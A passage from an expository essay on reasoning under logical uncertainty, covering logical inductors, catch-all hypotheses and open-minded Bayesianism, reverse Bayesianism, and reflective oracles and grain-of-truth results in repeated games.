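This makes P's beliefs about its own values accurate to any finite precision, but not exact. Some sentence G is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the principle would make P assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to G, which is a contradiction. So P(G) must be 1. But then P also assigns probability 1 to "P(G) is less than 1", which is false. The principle allows this mistake because P also assigns probability 1 to P(G) being greater than 0.99, 0.999, and so on, which makes the error smaller than any positive amount.

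Christiano and colleagues proved that such an assignment exists, also by a fixed-point argument. Because it is coherent, no program can compute it. Logical induction is computable, but it gives up perfect coherence and certainty on any given day.

The inductor also forms opinions about its later opinions. Its current probability for a sentence approaches the value it expects that probability to have on a chosen later day, so it does not expect to be talked into anything. A further theorem resembles van Fraassen's Reflection principle. Put roughly, it is

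P now (φ, given that my later probability for φ will be above p) ≥ p,

with an error that shrinks to zero. Asked how likely φ is if it will later be more than 95% sure of φ, the inductor answers with at least 95%, even if it now thinks φ is unlikely.

The precise theorem replaces the condition "above p" with a gradual one, which counts fully when the later probability is clearly above p and only partly when it is just above. This allows for exceptions such as a sentence φ which says that its own later price will be below 50 cents. If that price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, and the inductor can work this out in advance. It gives φ a very low probability on the assumption that the later price is exactly 50 cents, but about 50% on the assumption that the price is extremely close to 50 cents. It can therefore trust its later self in general while predicting that its later price for a paradoxical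 sentence like φ will be wrong.

The inductor's confidence in its axioms is similarly limited. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to the claim that no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer derives a contradiction from its axioms approaches 1 as n grows. But the axioms do not settle whether a proof of some length derives a contradiction, so its probability that none does stays below 1.

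All this self-knowledge is a by-product of the criterion. The algorithm corrects its errors because traders profit from them, not because it examines its opinions about its own prices and decides to set them differently. It would correct errors about prime numbers in the same way even if nobody ever asked about its own beliefs. Logical induction therefore shows that a reasoner can have accurate opinions about its own probabilities without contradiction, but it does not show that reflecting on those opinions improves them.

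### What the guarantees leave out

Almost every theorem describes what happens eventually. If you set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days, it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits from finitely many bad days.

A recent result in computer science shows how much this leaves open. The Exponential Time Hypothesis said, roughly, that solving 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time. Many arguments that other problems are hard relied on it. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted it with a computer-checked Lean proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both refutations came from reasoning, without new observations of the world.

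A reasoner that changes its mind only when it observes something has no account of how to respond to a refutation of the Riemann hypothesis. A logical inductor's probability for the hypothesis must eventually go to zero. But it could have assigned the hypothesis a probability of 0.95 until the day of the refutation, or for a thousand days afterwards, and still have satisfied the logical induction criterion. The theorems also don't support a mathematician in 2025 in giving the hypothesis 0.95 rather than 0.5, because they establish a lot about long series of similar sentences but very little about a single famous one.

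No program can calculate how long the inductor will take to become confident in any given theorem. Such a program would give, for any theorem and any level of confidence short of certainty, a day after which the inductor's probability for the theorem always stays above that level. One could then test whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the sentence's probability failed to stay above one of these levels after the corresponding day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this test would always give an answer, which is impossible for axioms that can describe computer programs.

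The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it runs a growing list of traders with a growing range of budgets. It then searches through possible prices, checking each set of prices against every combination of truth values for the sentences in the orders. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts observations by considering every possible computer program. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but its idea of weighting many predictors by their success and simplicity resembles methods that work well in practice.

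They also hoped that logical induction might lead to practical algorithms. One could choose a narrow subject, use only very simple traders, and find approximate prices by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. In 2016 they wrote that whether this would learn logical patterns well "remains to be tested".

A faster version would still not help the woman deciding whether to bet on 8,051 much. A logical inductor cannot direct its effort to one sentence, and it does not estimate whether more thinking would be worthwhile. Its reasons are also hard to follow, because a price combines the orders of many programs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that the way it updates is "not very transparent" in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the work.

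A logical inductor may also give bad answers when asked what would follow from a false statement. In 1993, before Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem was complete, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow about certain curves if the theorem were false. The people who worked out the consequences of the Exponential Time Hypothesis were doing the same kind of reasoning. Logically, though, a false mathematical statement implies every statement. A logical inductor may well give sensible answers to such questions before a proof appears, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem guaranteeing this.

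Two logical inductors with the same axioms may also disagree forever. They must eventually reach the same answer on any sentence that the axioms settle. If the axioms leave a sentence open, each inductor's probability must stay away from 0 and 1, but one could settle at 0.2 and the other at 0.7. No proof will ever show that either was right, so a trader in one market cannot count on profiting by copying the other market's prices. The self-trust theorem covers only an inductor's own later opinions, so it gives an inductor no reason to defer to another inductor's opinion on such a sentence.

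### The market as a model of science

In some ways, traders resemble scientific theories more closely than Bayesian hypotheses do. A Bayesian hypothesis must assign a probability to every possible observation, and only one hypothesis on the list can be true. A theory of the tides makes no prediction about inheritance, and both it and a theory of inheritance can be good. Traders can specialise in the same way. New traders also join the market every day, so the algorithm doesn't need to start with a complete list of ideas.

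The same method can work outside mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the sentences could describe the pixels in a webcam image, with the camera replacing the theorem prover. A single market could then include both observations and theorems. Such a market might seem to be what Einstein needed in 1915, since it could have one price for general relativity and another for the claim that the theory implies the known motion of Mercury.

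The price of the claim about Mercury would rise to $1 as the calculation became available. But none of the theorems implies that the price of general relativity should rise with it, a connection that Garber also had to assume. A trader based on general relativity could profit only from trades made after it joined the market, so it would earn nothing for matching an orbit that astronomers had already recorded. Scientists give more weight to successful predictions than to explanations of known facts, partly because someone can design a theory to fit known facts, but they don't ignore the known facts.

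Garrabrant and colleagues claim only a weak solution to the problem of old evidence. A logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in data it has already seen, but it gets its new "theories" by going through every efficient program in turn, whereas scientists usually try to improve the theories they already have. A trader can adjust its bets based on its record, but it cannot pass its money to an improved successor.

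The budgets make it hard to justify treating a trader's wealth as a measure of how much truth its theory contains. A trader's winnings do increase what it can stake, but its initial weight depends on its position in the list, and the proofs work for any computable list that includes every efficient trader. Moving a trader from third place to hundredth would divide its initial weight by 2⁹⁷ without making its theory any less accurate. Wealth also depends on the other traders. If ten traders bet on the same correct theory, they share the profit that one of them could have made alone, and a trader that is usually wrong can get rich from the one subject on which the market is worse.

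## Theories nobody has thought of: the catch-all hypothesis and growing awareness

A logical inductor adds new traders every day, but a Bayesian reasoner gives zero probability to any hypothesis missing from its list and cannot raise that probability even after someone proposes the hypothesis. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories.

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that scientists should divide their credence among the hypotheses somebody has seriously proposed and keep some for a catch-all hypothesis, which states that none of those hypotheses is true. When someone thinks of a new theory, scientists give it part of the catch-all's probability. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, use John Earman's phrase and say that the new theory is "shaved off" from the catch-all.

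### What "something else" predicts

Suppose a doctor gives influenza a credence of 0.5, pneumonia 0.3 and "something else" 0.2. A blood test then gives a result that has a probability of 0.1 given influenza and 0.2 given pneumonia. To conditionalise, she also needs the probability of the result given "something else". But that covers every other disease, including those nobody has described. If x stands for the missing number, her new credence in influenza is

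0.05 / (0.05 + 0.06 + 0.2x)

which is 0.45 if x is 0 and 0.16 if x is 1. Her credence in "something else" could be anywhere from 0 to 0.65. She does know that influenza and pneumonia are now in the ratio 5 to 6, because that ratio doesn't depend on x.

A colleague then suggests malaria, which she had not considered. Malaria gives the result a probability of 0.9. She moves half of the catch-all's prior to malaria and starts again.

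| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Pneumonia | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Malaria | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Something else | 0.1 | unknown | between 0 and 0.1 |

Her credences in the three named diseases are now in the ratio 5:6:9, so malaria is the most probable of them. But her credence in malaria could still be anything from 0.30 to 0.45, and her credence in "something else" could be as high as 0.33.

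The colleague's suggestion also shows that x could never have been below 0.45, because half of the old catch-all makes the result 90% likely. If the doctor had guessed that x was 0.1, her credence in influenza after the test would have been 0.38. It must now fall to 0.25 or less, although she has no new test result. She has learned something by thinking, and conditionalisation doesn't allow for this, just as it doesn't allow for learning the factors of 8,051 by working them out.

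Some cosmologists have tried to give the catch-all hypothesis a likelihood anyway. Around 2010, a group that included Roberto Trotta and Glenn Starkman compared several theories of dark energy with an unknown model, whose probability they called "doubt". They could not say what this model predicted, so they worked out the best fit to the data that it could achieve, which gave them an upper limit on doubt. They concluded that the data left little room for improving on the standard theory, in which the density of dark energy never changes.

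The doctor could copy them by setting x to 1, but she would learn only that her credence in "something else" should be at most 0.65. Such an upper limit is more informative when a known hypothesis fits the result well. If influenza and pneumonia had made the result 80% and 90% likely, the limit would have been 0.23. Both limits also depend on her initial credence of 0.2 in the catch-all.

### Can a Bayesian do without a catch-all?

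The philosopher Wesley Salmon complained of the catch-all's "utter intractability", and many others have concluded that Bayesians must either leave it out or change their theory. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) defends both the catch-all and orthodox Bayesianism. Someone who receives a wrapped book might think of only two possibilities, a novel and a collection of poems. If they know that the giver loves experimental literature, they can reasonably be confident that the book is neither. Physicists who know how many past theories failed can likewise be confident that the true theory is one nobody has formulated.

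De Canson adds that named hypotheses can be just as obscure as the catch-all. A layman who hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand neither any better than "something else".

On this view, a coherent reasoner has a catch-all whether or not she expects to think of anything new. Anyone with a credence in rain must also have a credence in no rain, and anyone with credences in "novel" and "poems" must also have one in "neither". When the recipient later thinks of short stories, she divides "neither" into "short stories" and "something else". She would likewise divide "poems" if she realised that poems can be in prose or verse. De Canson therefore describes growing awareness as a growing ability to tell possibilities apart, while the set of possibilities stays the same.

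In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can make sense of the catch-all in this way. To understand "everything other than what I can describe", she would seem to have to grasp all the possibilities, including those she cannot describe. They accept that people can have credences in vague propositions, but see no reason to assume that every rational person's possibilities add up to all the ways the world could be.

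De Canson shows that a person can have good reasons for a credence in the catch-all, but those reasons mostly bear on its prior. The recipient can use the giver's taste to judge how likely "neither" is before she picks up the parcel, but not how likely such a book is to weigh 300 grams. The doctor needs to estimate how likely her evidence is if the patient has a disease she hasn't thought of, and knowing that her colleagues often overlook diseases would not help her do that.

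### Open-minded Bayesianism

In 2016 Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn turned Shimony's idea into a set of rules, which they called open-minded Bayesianism. In the "vocal" version, the reasoner writes symbols for the catch-all's prior and likelihood and carries them through every calculation, like the x above. This keeps the unknowns visible, but it leaves the doctor without a numerical probability for any disease.

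The "silent" version drops the catch-all. The doctor then sets her credences on the assumption that one of the named diseases is the right one. Before she hears about malaria, her credences are 5/11 for influenza and 6/11 for pneumonia. When malaria comes up, she chooses a credence for it and scales down the other two by the same factor. If she chooses 0.45, they fall to 0.25 and 0.30.

However, the silent version doesn't require her to choose 0.45. She could choose 0.01 or 0.99 and ignore the blood test. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a hybrid. The doctor leaves the catch-all out of her calculations until someone suggests a new disease. She then gives the new disease part of the catch-all's original prior and recalculates everything as if that disease had been on the list from the beginning. With the numbers in the table, this gives credences of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45.

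These credences still assume that the patient has one of the three diseases, but the doctor has to treat a patient who may have none of them. Sterkenburg and de Heide acknowledge this worry but point out that statisticians normally work this way, calculating within a model without claiming that it is true. The doctor's credences also change in a way that conditionalisation does not permit whenever she adds a disease to the list. Howson considered the complaint that this makes a person's probabilities inconsistent over time, and replied "so what?" The Dutch book argument gives him some support, since a bookie who cannot foresee the new hypothesis cannot plan bets around it.

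### An endless stream of false theories

If the true hypothesis is on a Bayesian's list from the start, the Bayesian's forecasts will, with probability 1, converge on the true probabilities. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that an open-minded Bayesian has the same guarantee from the moment someone proposes the truth, as long as people propose only finitely many hypotheses after that. The guarantee fails if people never stop proposing new hypotheses, and whoever proposes the truth cannot know that the search is over.

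Suppose a coin is fair, and the reasoner's only hypothesis is that it is fair. After 20 flips, someone proposes that those exact 20 results were bound to happen and that the next flip has a 90% chance of landing heads. The reasoner gives this new hypothesis a prior of only 0.001. But those 20 results had a probability of about one in a million under the fair-coin hypothesis, so seeing them multiplies the odds on the new hypothesis by about a million. The reasoner becomes 99.9% sure of it and forecasts heads with a probability of about 0.9.

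A later hypothesis can do the same. In Sterkenburg and de Heide's proof, each new hypothesis gets half the prior of the one before, so the catch-all's probability never runs out. In the simplest case, the wait before each new hypothesis need only be one flip longer than the last to offset the smaller prior. The reasoner's forecasts are then badly wrong infinitely often, although the true hypothesis is on its list and keeps its share of the prior. Earman had the opposite worry, that late theories would get priors too small to give them a chance.

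Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair is to treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the reasoner did, so the 20 flips count neither for nor against it. The hypothesis starts with a credence of 0.001 and can gain more only by predicting flips that haven't happened yet. They took the idea from research on online learning, which studies how to combine the forecasts of several experts as results come in.

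To prove that the repair works, they multiply the probabilities that the reasoner gave each outcome just before it occurred. Without the repair, this product can shrink to a negligible fraction of the probability that the true hypothesis gave the same outcomes. With the repair, once the truth is on the list, the product never falls below some fixed fraction of that probability, however long the sequence. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that the reasoner's forecasts of the next outcome converge on the true probabilities with probability 1.

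Sterkenburg and de Heide expect a similar result for forecasts about the more distant future, but have not proved it. Their guarantee also applies only once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, so it does not help a reasoner whose colleagues never think of it.

The repair makes the reasoner ignore old evidence when assessing new theories. The probability of the blood result given the doctor's two named diseases together was 0.1375, so she must also use 0.1375 as its probability given malaria, instead of 0.9. Her credence in malaria is then 0.11 rather than 0.45, although malaria is the only one of the three diseases that makes the result likely. Mercury's orbit would likewise not count as evidence for general relativity.

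Some philosophers would welcome this, because they think that if someone proposes a hypothesis because of certain evidence, letting that evidence also raise its probability counts the evidence twice. This objection is fair for the coin hypothesis, whose author wrote it to fit the flips. It is much less convincing for malaria, because doctors had described the disease's effects on the blood long before this patient fell ill. The rule treats the two cases alike because it depends only on when a hypothesis joined the list.

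### Do the old credences keep their proportions?

Open-minded Bayesians keep influenza and pneumonia in the ratio 5 to 6 when malaria joins the list. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule of this kind in 2013 and named it reverse Bayesianism. In Steele and Stefánsson's version, if A and B are incompatible and a person gives each of them a positive credence, then becoming aware of something new should leave their ratio unchanged:

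new Cr(A) / new Cr(B) = old Cr(A) / old Cr(B)

The rule covers only basic propositions, which don't contain "and", "or" or "not". If it also applied to "influenza" and "not influenza", no credence could fall to make room for a new disease.

The rule often seems right, but not always. Someone who thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French has no reason to change that ratio on realising that it might be a drama. But Steele and Stefánsson describe a man who sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning his birthday party. This new idea makes it more probable, relative to an affair, that they are just friends, even though he had already considered both possibilities.

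The rule can also fail when a new idea only divides up old possibilities. Suppose the filmgoer realises that the film's language might be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner would choose something easy, and she associates easy language with thrillers. A thriller then becomes more probable relative to a comedy.

A defender could say that in these cases the person first becomes aware of the new possibility, which leaves the old ratios unchanged, and then changes her credences for some other reason. Steele and Stefánsson reply that only the new idea prompts the second change. They conclude that there is no general way to identify the credences that a new idea leaves unchanged. They would keep reverse Bayesianism only for pairs of propositions to which the new idea is evidentially irrelevant.

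In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) uses two cases to argue that this restriction also fails. In the first, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. She hears singing in the shower and gives a credence of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob, the only tenant she knows of. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to see the toss of a ten-pence coin that she knows is fair. She believes the tails side always shows a lion, and then finds out that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If the new possibility gets a credence of 0.2 in each case, it seems natural to change the credences as follows.

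| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer in the shower | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The guest still thinks the landlord and Bob are equally likely to be the singer, and becomes more confident that the singer is a tenant. The person with the coin becomes less confident of seeing a lion, while heads and tails remain equally probable. Unrestricted reverse Bayesianism gives the wrong answer in both cases. Before the new idea, "Bob" had the same credence as "a tenant", and "lion" the same as "tails". Keeping each pair equal would require giving the other tenant and Stonehenge zero credence.

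In an earlier manuscript, Steele and Stefánsson defined a new possibility as irrelevant to two propositions if it is incompatible with both. This gives the right answer for the shower. But Stonehenge is incompatible with both heads and a lion, so their probabilities would have to stay equal, at 0.4 each. The person would then give tails a probability of 0.6 on a coin she knows is fair.

The two cases have the same starting credences and the same logical relations between propositions, so no rule based only on those things can get both cases right. Tails stays at 0.5 because the person knows that the coin is fair, and her credences about a single toss do not capture that knowledge.

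Mahtani concludes that people often have attitudes to possibilities they have not consciously considered. A guest who learned that a house had another tenant would be mildly surprised if she was new there and the house looked communal, but astonished if she had often stayed there with close friends who had never mentioned anyone else. If she already had some disposition to believe in another tenant, ordinary conditionalisation might explain how her beliefs change when she hears an unfamiliar voice. This may be right for tenants and coins, but Mahtani does not extend it to radically new concepts such as curved spacetime, about which a physicist in 1850 had no opinion, even an unconscious one.

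Roussos responds in *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024) by dividing the process into two stages. A person first revises her awareness by deciding how the new possibilities relate to the old ones, then extends her credences to them. The person with the coin, for instance, might decide that her earlier reasoning was really about heads and tails, and that the lion was a detail. A reformulated version of reverse Bayesianism, applied after that decision, can handle Mahtani's cases. However, the result depends largely on the decision, which Roussos's model leaves to the person. Roussos advises her to disturb as little as possible of her earlier reasoning about how the possibilities fit together.

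### Doubting the prior itself

A new idea might also give someone a reason to distrust her old prior altogether. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, represents this with second-order probabilities. The reasoner assigns a probability to each of several priors and uses the most probable one. When she becomes aware of something new, she extends each prior in ways that preserve its old ratios and divides that prior's probability among its extensions. She then uses whichever extension is most probable.

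Suppose she is 90% confident in a prior that makes rain and no rain equally likely, and 10% confident in one that makes rain twice as likely as no rain. She then realises that it might be windy. There are many ways to add wind to a prior without changing the ratio of rain to no rain. If she considers ten ways of extending the first prior and finds them equally plausible, each gets 9%. If she considers only one way of extending the second, it keeps the full 10% and becomes her most probable prior, so she now thinks rain is twice as likely as no rain. To an observer she seems to have broken reverse Bayesianism, although she applied it to every prior and to her probabilities for the priors.

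Schipper suggests this might suit ideas that transform a person's outlook. But in the example, the reasoner's favoured prior loses because she divided it into more pieces, not because she learned anything against it. If she had averaged the priors instead of picking one, her credence in rain would have been 0.52 both before and after she thought of wind. Schipper concedes that picking the most probable prior gives the rule a "non-Bayesian flavor".

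There is little experimental evidence on whether people follow reverse Bayesianism. Schipper reports that an earlier experiment could not reject one of its main assumptions, that people's attitude to risk stays the same as their awareness grows. But the participants only became aware of additional outcomes in some lotteries, a much smaller change than learning of a new scientific theory.

### Listing every hypothesis in advance

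A reasoner with a complete list of theories would never need to add to it. Solomonoff's theory of induction comes close to this by listing every possible computer program. It gives a program k bits long a prior weight of 2^(−k), so shorter programs count for more. By the same reasoning as for the expert with a credence of 1/8, the method's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any k-bit program by at most k bits. If some program describes the world, the method must eventually predict almost as well as that program does.

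No computer can run Solomonoff's method, partly because no program can determine in general which programs will ever produce an output. In 1963 Hilary Putnam gave an argument which implies that any method a computer can run must leave something out. For any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for the next digit, we can build a sequence that defeats it. The next digit is 1 if the program gives 1 a probability of at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The program never gives the correct digit a probability above 1/2, so it does no better than someone tossing a coin. Yet the sequence follows a simple rule, which a computer can apply by running the program.

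The coin watcher that starts from Beta(1, 1) shows how simple such a sequence can be. It first gives 1 a probability of 1/2, so the next digit is 1. It then gives 1 a probability of 2/3, so the next digit is 0. This brings the probability back to 1/2, and the sequence continues as 101010 forever. The pattern is easy to see, but a reasoner that considers only fixed biases never learns it. Solomonoff's method escapes the argument only because no computer can run it. Sterkenburg and de Heide cite Putnam for the general point that no Bayesian can include every possible truth in its prior, "not even in theory".

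The philosopher Sven Neth has argued that two common defences of Solomonoff's method conflict. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so a hypothesis that is simple in one language may be complicated in another, and the choice of language looks arbitrary. Defenders reply that the choice makes no difference in the long run, because the predictions from different languages converge as data accumulate. When critics object that the method is not computable, defenders reply that a computer can approximate it. Neth points out that the computable approximations do not always converge with one another. Defenders who rely on an approximation therefore cannot appeal to convergence to answer the objection that the choice of language is arbitrary, since the version that is guaranteed to converge is not computable.

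An approximation may still work well in practice. But there will always be computable patterns it cannot learn, so its user needs a way to add new hypotheses, as the doctor does.

### Who does the thinking

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo draws on the philosophy of science to object to Bayesianism as a theory of knowledge, not to the statistical techniques of the same name. Ngo argues that the hard part of reasoning is building good theories, and that a framework for assigning credences to finished propositions is of little use for that. The doctor's case fits this view. Her opinion improved because a colleague mentioned malaria, and more careful arithmetic would not have helped.

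A Bayesian can accept this and claim a smaller role for the theory. Sterkenburg and de Heide borrow a remark from the statistician Dennis Lindley, who credited it to de Finetti: once you have a model, reasoning is mere calculation, but constructing the model requires thinking. They ask only how to calculate with a new hypothesis after somebody has supplied it. This division of labour is reasonable, and the trouble with the endless stream of false theories shows that the calculation is far from trivial. But none of the rules for open-minded or reverse Bayesians would have led the doctor to think of malaria.

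Sterkenburg and de Heide also leave open when a reasoner should start looking for new hypotheses. They suggest that it should do so when the data fit its current hypotheses poorly, perhaps as measured by a formal test. A reasoner that waits for a very poor fit may keep a false theory too long, but one that reacts to every surprise will admit many hypotheses that merely fit the noise. The doctor's blood result had a probability of 0.1375 given the diseases on her list, which is low enough to notice but doesn't show that the list was wrong.

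## Two reasoners that predict each other

When two equally capable reasoners try to predict each other, each one's list of hypotheses will usually leave out the truth, no matter how long anyone thinks. The doctor's list, by contrast, left out malaria only because nobody had thought of it.

In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each secretly choose heads or tails. Ann wins if they choose the same side, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose each treats the other as a coin with an unknown fixed bias, starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior. Ann then plays whichever side Ben has played more often, and Ben plays the opposite of whichever side Ann has played more often. If both play heads when the counts are tied, Ben plays heads once, tails 5 times, heads 9 times, and so on, with each run four rounds longer than the last. Ann's runs lengthen in the same way. Anyone watching could soon predict almost every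 move, but Ann's and Ben's own forecasts approach 50%.

Ann's list of possible opponents includes only those who ignore her moves, but Ben counts them. She could add "Ben plays the opposite of my usual side" to her list, but then she would play differently, and Ben would face an opponent missing from his own list. If he added the new Ann, he would play differently too, and her list would again be incomplete. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop and concludes that the players need a list that already contains the best players who use that list.

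A longer list usually has the same gap, because finding the best reply to everything on a list tends to take more computation than any item on it. A Bayesian therefore usually has to be more powerful than what it predicts, and two players cannot each be more powerful than the other. Even Solomonoff's method, which considers every computer program, leaves out a second reasoner that uses the same method, because no program can run that method.

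Knowing exactly how the opponent thinks would not help either. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine players with unlimited computing power who have each other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's program, neither program ever finishes. No other method could give both players perfect predictions. If Ann were going to play heads, Ben would foresee this and play tails, but Ann would foresee that and play tails too.

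### A grain of truth

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing each move, given everything that has happened so far. A player has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players are using. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best strategy for a player who spreads its credence over the whole set. If all the players use such a set, each can give positive probability to the others' strategies.

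In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied games that repeat forever, in which each player knows its own payoffs and sees every move. They showed that if the players have a grain of truth and always do what is best by their own credences, their forecasts of one another become accurate, and they end up playing almost exactly as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own strategy, and in an approximate one, no player could gain more than some small amount ε by doing so. In a single round of matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each side with probability 1/2.

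For a long time, people knew only small sets of strategies with the required property. One comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The set contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", plus the strategy of never defecting first. If a player considers only these strategies, its own best strategy is one of them, whatever credences it starts with. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, makes the best strategy fall outside the set.

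Several impossibility results suggested that no rich set existed. Dean Foster and Peyton Young imagined adding a tiny random number to each payoff in a game like matching pennies. Ann and Ben would then almost never value their two options exactly equally, so neither would have a reason to choose at random. If they learned to predict each other, each would want to exploit the other's next move, and they could not both succeed. So they must either fail to learn to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions.

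### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way for each player to predict the other without an endless loop. They gave both players access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could answer. Its questions all have the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The program M can toss coins, and it can also consult the oracle. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every program that is sure to finish with an output of 0 or 1:

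- if P(M outputs 1) > p, it answers yes;
- if P(M outputs 1) < p, it answers no;
- if P(M outputs 1) = p, it may answer at random, with any probabilities.

The smallest interesting example is a program M that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. M queries the oracle on whether M's probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes, and M would never output 1. If 1 − q were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer no, and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2. The oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, and either answer is acceptable because the true probability is exactly 1/2.

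If M asked about 0.8 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes 20% of the time, so that M would output 1 exactly 80% of the time. A logical inductor handles a similar sentence about its own prices by keeping that sentence's price very close to 80 cents. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can satisfy the rules for all such programs.

Ann and Ben can now play matching pennies by asking the oracle one question each. Ann asks whether Ben's program plays heads with probability above 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is yes. Ben asks the same about Ann's program, and plays tails if the answer is yes. If Ben's probability of heads were above 1/2, Ann would always play heads, so Ben would always play tails. If it were below 1/2, Ann would always play tails, so Ben would always play heads. Both are contradictions, so his probability must be 1/2, and similar reasoning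 gives 1/2 for Ann. These probabilities are the game's Nash equilibrium, and the oracle supplies all the randomness.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who use the oracle in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. The oracle can therefore settle questions the players would otherwise have to settle themselves. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and will pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle makes them both keep left and another makes them both keep right, without either driver learning anything about the other's habits.

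### Playing without knowing the game

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a rich set of environments with a grain of truth. Their reasoner considers every environment that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. To choose between two actions, it asks the oracle which has the higher expected payoff, and if the payoffs are equal, the oracle's random answer breaks the tie. A program with access to the oracle can therefore carry out the reasoner's whole strategy, so the set includes environments that contain other reasoners of the same kind.

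This doesn't contradict Foster and Young. The programs on the list can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the list cannot cover payoffs altered by arbitrary random numbers. The oracle can also shift the reasoner's forecasts enough to make two options exactly equal in value.

Having the truth on the list is still not enough if the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example using matching pennies, with two players we can call Ann and Ben. Ann wins when the coins match, and Ben wins when they differ. Ann repeats heads, heads, tails forever and Ben always plays heads, so Ann wins two-thirds of the rounds. Ann could win every round by always playing heads, and Ben could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each starts out almost certain that changing routine would earn them nothing ever again. Each also correctly predicts what the current routine will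 earn, so neither sees a reason to change. Both are coherent, update by conditionalisation and have the truth on their lists, but they never collect the evidence that would correct them.

Leike and colleagues adopted Thompson sampling as the remedy. From time to time, the player picks a hypothesis at random, using its current credences as the probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were certain. Eventually Ann will act on the hypothesis that playing heads every time is safe. If all the players use this method, the probability that each is within ε of its best reply approaches 1 in any computable game, even if they start out unaware that other players exist. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs.

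Players that use Thompson sampling still update their credences by conditionalisation, but they no longer always choose the action those credences recommend. Some of their experiments may also do permanent damage. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the guarantee allows this, because every strategy counts as optimal for a player that can no longer affect anything.

### Later results on self-prediction

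Leike and colleagues also said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply to Bayesian players who do know the game, but they did not fully prove it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, 2025) proves it. If the players know the rules of a repeated game, and each starts with some credence in every strategy that can use the oracle, they eventually play almost exactly as in an approximate Nash equilibrium. Players of matching pennies who care mainly about the current round end up close to 50/50. This is surprising because a Bayesian always has some definite choice that is, by its own credences, at least as good as randomising. The players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesians.

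Wyeth and colleagues then applied the same method to an agent that is unsure of its own strategy. The agent predicts what it will do later and chooses its next action on that basis, instead of planning all its future moves. They showed that, with a reflective oracle, the strategies the agent thinks it might be following can include the one it is actually following.

Meulemans and colleagues go further and give the agent a single set of credences about whole universes that contain it. Its own actions are then evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose the agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Under ordinary game theory, it should defect, since its choice has no effect on the copy. But if the agent cooperates, it learns that the copy is cooperating too, and it prefers that outcome to mutual defection.

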